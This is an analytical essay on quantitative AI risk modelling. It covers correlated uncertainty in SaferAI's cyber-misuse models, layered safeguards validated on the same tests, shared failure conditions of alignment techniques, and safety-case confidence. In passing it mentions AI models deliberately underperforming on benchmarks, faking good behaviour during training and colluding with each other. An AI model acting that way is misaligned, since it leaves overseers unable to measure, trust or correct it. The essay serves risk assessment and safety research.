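In late 2025 the research organization SaferAI published quantitative models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

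Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The modellers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. An attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario, so the probability of success is the product of the step probabilities. The same AND logic applies to redundant valves that all have to fail.

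The modellers first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. They then linked the factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. They asked experts what value each factor would have if a given task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve.

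The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five security experts with different backgrounds.

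In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. This removed part of the high tail that had raised the original mean, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

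The simulated experts also share a source of error because all five are the same language model. Averaging their answers cannot remove a mistake that the model makes in every role. For the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. If the model also underestimates such quantities in the other eight scenarios, all eight results are too low.

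### What the simulation draws once

In the simulation, the steps of an attack share only part of the uncertainty about how much AI helps. In each trial, the program picks one expert at random and draws a separate value for each factor from that expert's distributions. The benchmark scores stay the same throughout the trial.

If one expert is more pessimistic than another about every step, the calculation preserves that pattern, so it avoids the shuffling of answers between respondents that nearly halved the mean in the survey based on Carlsmith's questions. But it does not carry each expert's own uncertainty about how much AI helps from one step to the next.

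Suppose an expert is unsure whether a model that solves benchmark tasks is equally useful in a real attack. If it is, the attacker has a 70% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, and if it isn't, the chance is 30%. The expert thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the average chance for each step is 50%. Drawing the probability separately for each step gives a 3.1% chance of completing all five, but the correct figure is 8.5%, because the same case applies to every step.

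State-of-knowledge correlation has a smaller effect when the probabilities are higher and less uncertain. For the ransomware scenario without AI, Murray and colleagues published best guesses for three steps of 50% (90% range 20–90%), 70% (25–90%) and 90% (75–95%). Using the same percentile for all three steps in each trial, instead of drawing them separately, would raise the mean probability of completing them by only about 17%. A 1 in 1,000 chance of valve failure could turn out to be five times higher than expected, which is impossible for a step with a 70% chance of success.

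Dependence could matter more for the quantities than for the probabilities, because the human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack. If an expert knew each of these three quantities only to within a factor of three, and all three rose and fell together, the mean damage would be 3.8 times what separate draws give, the same ratio as for three identical components with an error factor of 3. Murray and colleagues mention a related effect that their models ignore, which is that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. Some of the dependence could also be negative. For instance, the simulated experts expected attackers who made more attempts to run a greater risk of being caught.

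The modellers' method of conditioning can also miss some of the dependence between steps. They ask experts for the probability of success at each step given success at the previous one, and argue that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps. That is true if success at one step implies success at every earlier one. But when the steps share an unknown, an expert who updates only on the previous step will underestimate the overall probability of success.

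Suppose the target is equally likely to have weak defences, which give the attacker a 90% chance of success at each step, or strong ones, which give 10%. After one success, the chance of success at the next step is 82%. If the expert uses 82% for every later step, the estimated chance of completing all the steps is 8% too low for three steps and about half the correct figure for ten.

Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. The test does not vary the dependence between steps, so it cannot show how much a shared draw would change the results.

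### When tests understate what an AI model can do

Every estimate in these risk models depends on the benchmark scores being accurate. A score can be too low because the testers did not get the AI model's best performance, or because the AI model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues call this a potential "massive common cause" of underestimated risk across all their risk models, and expect that its probability would outweigh every other parameter if they included it. In the terms used for pumps, this is a shared assumption rather than a common cause failure, because the dependence would disappear if someone learned the AI model's true ability.

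Suppose each of the nine scenarios causes $100 million of damage a year if the scores are right and $1 billion if they are too low, and there is a 10% chance that they are too low. The mean total is $1.71 billion a year whether an analyst samples that chance once for all nine scenarios or separately for each. But with separate samples, the chance that all nine estimates are too low is one in a billion instead of 10%, and the standard deviation of the total is a third of its correct value.

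As with the 16 single-valve cut sets, the total has the right mean but looks much more certain than it is. Within each scenario, the steps are multiplied, so separate draws would also make the mean too low.

### Three safeguards that rely on the same tests

Developers often protect an AI model with several layers of safeguards. For example, they might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add one filter for users' requests and another for the model's answers. If any one layer is enough to prevent harm, harm occurs only when all of them fail. This makes layered safeguards the closest AI equivalent of redundant valves.

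Suppose a developer tests three safeguard layers on the same set of misuse attempts. There is a 90% probability that the set is representative of real misuse, in which case each layer fails 2% of the time. Otherwise, each layer fails 50% of the time. In either case, the layers fail independently.

The average failure probability for one layer is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8%.

Multiplying three of these averages gives 0.03%. The correct calculation works out the probability of a triple failure in each case and then averages:

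0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25%.

The correct figure is 40 times as high. More than 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the tests are unrepresentative.

| Layers | Multiplying the averages | Correct mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.46% | 2.5% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.031% | 1.25% | 40 |
| 4 | 0.0021% | 0.63% | 290 |

The fourth layer only halves the risk of harm. If three layers have already failed, the tests were almost certainly unrepresentative, so the fourth has about a 50% chance of failing too. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates would give too large a benefit, with each new layer making harm about 15 times less likely.

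Halving the probability that the tests are unrepresentative, from 10% to 5%, would halve the mean, while reducing each layer's failure rate in the tests from 2% to 1% would leave it at 1.25%.

Another option is to replace the third layer with one whose reliability the developer has established from separate evidence. The other two layers fail together 2.5% of the time, so if the new layer fails 6.8% of the time, all three fail together 0.17% of the time. A new layer that failed 20% of the time would be about three times as likely to fail, on average, as the layer it replaces, but all three would still fail together only 0.5% of the time, less than half the original figure.

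Greater confidence in the tests lowers the correct mean but increases the relative error from multiplying the averages. If the probability that the tests are representative were 99% instead of 90%, the correct mean would fall to 0.13%, which is over 80 times the 0.0015% given by multiplying the averages.

These figures are for one attempt at misuse. If people make many attempts and one success is enough to cause harm, the successes combine by OR logic, as failures do among valves that all have to open. With 100 independent attempts, the multiplied averages give a 3% chance of at least one success, but the correct figure is 10%. With 1,000 attempts, they give 27%, but the correct figure is 11%, because even 1,000 attempts will probably all fail if the tests are representative. An analyst who ignores the shared uncertainty can therefore underestimate the risk from one attempt and overestimate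 the risk from many.

### Layers that fail on the same inputs

The doubt about the tests is separate from the possibility that the safeguards fail together. For example, two filters built from the same AI model might both miss the same kind of request. This is equivalent to common cause failure in pumps.

Suppose the tests are known to be representative and each layer fails 2% of the time, but one in ten of those failures happens on a request that defeats all three layers. The probability of a triple failure is then about 0.2%, compared with 0.0008% if the layers fail independently. Adding back the 10% chance that the tests are unrepresentative and each layer fails half the time raises the mean to 1.7%, if the same one-in-ten fraction applies in that case.

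A developer can look for joint failures by running all three layers on the same inputs. In 10,000 test attempts, the layers would all fail together about 0.08 times on average if they were independent, and about 20 times if they had the common weakness. But the developer still wouldn't know from this experiment whether the test attempts resemble real ones. Building the filters from different AI models could reduce joint failures, but this doubt would remain if the developer still tested them all on the same collection of attempts.

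### Whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions

The same question arises for techniques that aim to make an AI system safe through its training or design. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

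Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- AI systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
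- AI systems apply what they learn in safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours those rated highly | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 | 0 |
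| Debate | Two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the AI | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

The three techniques at the top of the table share five failure conditions and differ only in that collusion cannot defeat human feedback. They are also the easiest to use with current training methods. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. The three-layer example supports this, since a less reliable layer with separate evidence reduced the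 total risk.

Dung and Mai suggest combining debate and representation engineering because they share only one weakness, dangerous generalization from safety training. But techniques with different weaknesses can be hard to combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit current training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that an AI learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design. A developer might therefore be unable to combine the techniques that would give the most protection.

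Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are debatable. In their table, neither faked good behaviour nor collusion is a failure condition for iterated amplification, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. More importantly, they list a condition if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure. Two techniques with the same condition might both fail in 5% of the cases where it holds, or in all of them. The table shows which assumptions to include in a risk model, but not the failure probabilities under each.

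### Confidence in safety cases

Developers can also make a safety case, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied how confidence in the parts of such an argument determines confidence in its conclusion.

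They worked with part of a published template, the argument that developers could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. They compared two ways of combining the probabilities of its claims. The product method multiplies the probabilities that the claims are true. The sum-of-doubts method adds the probabilities that they are false and subtracts the total from 100%. For three claims at 60%, 90% and 80%, the product method gives 43% and the sum-of-doubts method gives 30%.

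To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with only seven components, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify such high confidence, especially for claims that involve predicting the future.

But dependence between the claims can make this requirement less severe. The conclusion is undermined if any one claim is false, just as a system that needs every valve to open fails if any one valve stays shut. Under this OR logic, a doubt shared by all the claims leaves more confidence in the conclusion than separate doubts would. If seven claims are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, confidence in the conclusion is 93%. If all seven depend completely on one piece of evidence that has a 99% chance of being sound, confidence is 99%.

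The sum of doubts does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both methods. The probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the individual doubts, however the claims are related. The method therefore gives a safe lower limit on confidence in an argument in which every claim is necessary, but that limit may be too low to be useful. In Barrett and colleagues' example, it was negative, so they rounded it up to zero.

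A shared assumption is dangerous when several arguments support the same conclusion and any one of them would be enough. Barrett and colleagues suggest that this structure might make high confidence easier to reach. Three independent arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, would leave only a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. If all three depend on the same test results, that chance could be as high as 10%.

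A developer might argue that an AI model cannot carry out a certain attack, and also that safeguards would stop it if it tried. Both arguments could rely on tests that understate what the model can do.

Barrett and colleagues used a safety case method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers should consider small systematic doubts that affect several items of evidence and can adjust a calculated probability by hand. But the researchers found no procedure in it for assessing the risk from the remaining doubts, so developers still have to work out how much a shared doubt changes the result.

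### Why modellers assume independence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported on a workshop of 22 experts and reviewed the field. It found that most current models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption it called "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

Jackson and colleagues also explain why modellers find dependence hard to include. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Experts would have to judge each correlation with little or no data, and their judgments could be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to build models with few parameters.

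Murray and colleagues say that collecting expert estimates for one risk model can already take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. Linking a factor to two benchmarks instead of one would raise the number of questions from five to 25. They also wanted their calculations to be easy to follow and reproduce, and left out copulas, a mathematical tool for linking distributions without naming a cause.

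These are good reasons not to estimate 45 separate correlations, but much weaker reasons to leave out a single assumption that affects every step. For a model with ten parameters, a yes-or-no assumption adds 11 numbers, made up of one probability and a second estimate for each parameter.

### Making the assumption a variable

Carlsmith's remedy, making a shared factor a step of its own, also works in a simulation. The analyst can apply it in four steps:

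1. State it as a proposition that evidence could support or refute, such as "the tests are representative of real misuse".
2. Estimate its probability, then estimate each step or safeguard twice, once assuming that it is true and once assuming that it is false.
3. In each trial, draw once whether it is true and use the matching estimates everywhere.
4. Report the result for each case as well as the overall mean.

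SaferAI's models are well suited to representing shared uncertainty because the benchmark scores feed into many factors. Murray and colleagues note that an analyst can enter a range of possible scores instead of a fixed one. But the models have separate entries for Cybench and BountyBench, and poor testing could lower both scores. If each score had a 10% chance of being too low, drawing them independently would give a 1% chance that both are. If both scores depended on a single variable for testing quality, that chance could be as high as 10%.

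No one will be able to identify the cause of some dependence between factors. The analyst can then run the model twice and compare the results, as for valves that are similar but not identical, first drawing each factor separately and then using the same percentile for every factor. When the model multiplies its factors, using the same percentile gives the highest mean that their distributions allow. Separate draws give the lowest mean only if no factors depend negatively on one another.

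Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing their results. They argue that agreement between the results should increase confidence and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter. However, if all the models use the same benchmark scores or the same experts, their results could agree and still all be wrong.

Reporting each case separately matters because the overall mean depends on numbers that are hard to justify. In the three-layer example, the chance that all the layers fail is 0.0008% if the tests are representative and 12.5% if they are not. The mean of 1.25% depends on a 10% chance that the tests are unrepresentative and a guess that each layer would then fail half the time. If each would fail 30% of the time instead, the mean would be 0.27%, and at 80% it would be 5.1%. A reader who sees both cases can recalculate the mean with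 a different probability that the tests are representative, without rebuilding the model.

A single layer would fail at very different rates in the two cases, so a few examples of real misuse could almost settle which one is true. If one layer stopped five real attempts out of five, the probability that the tests are unrepresentative would fall from 10% to 0.4%, and the mean probability that all three layers fail would fall from 1.25% to 0.05%. This inference would require that the five attempts were typical of those the safeguards will face later, and that the developer could reliably notice any that got through.
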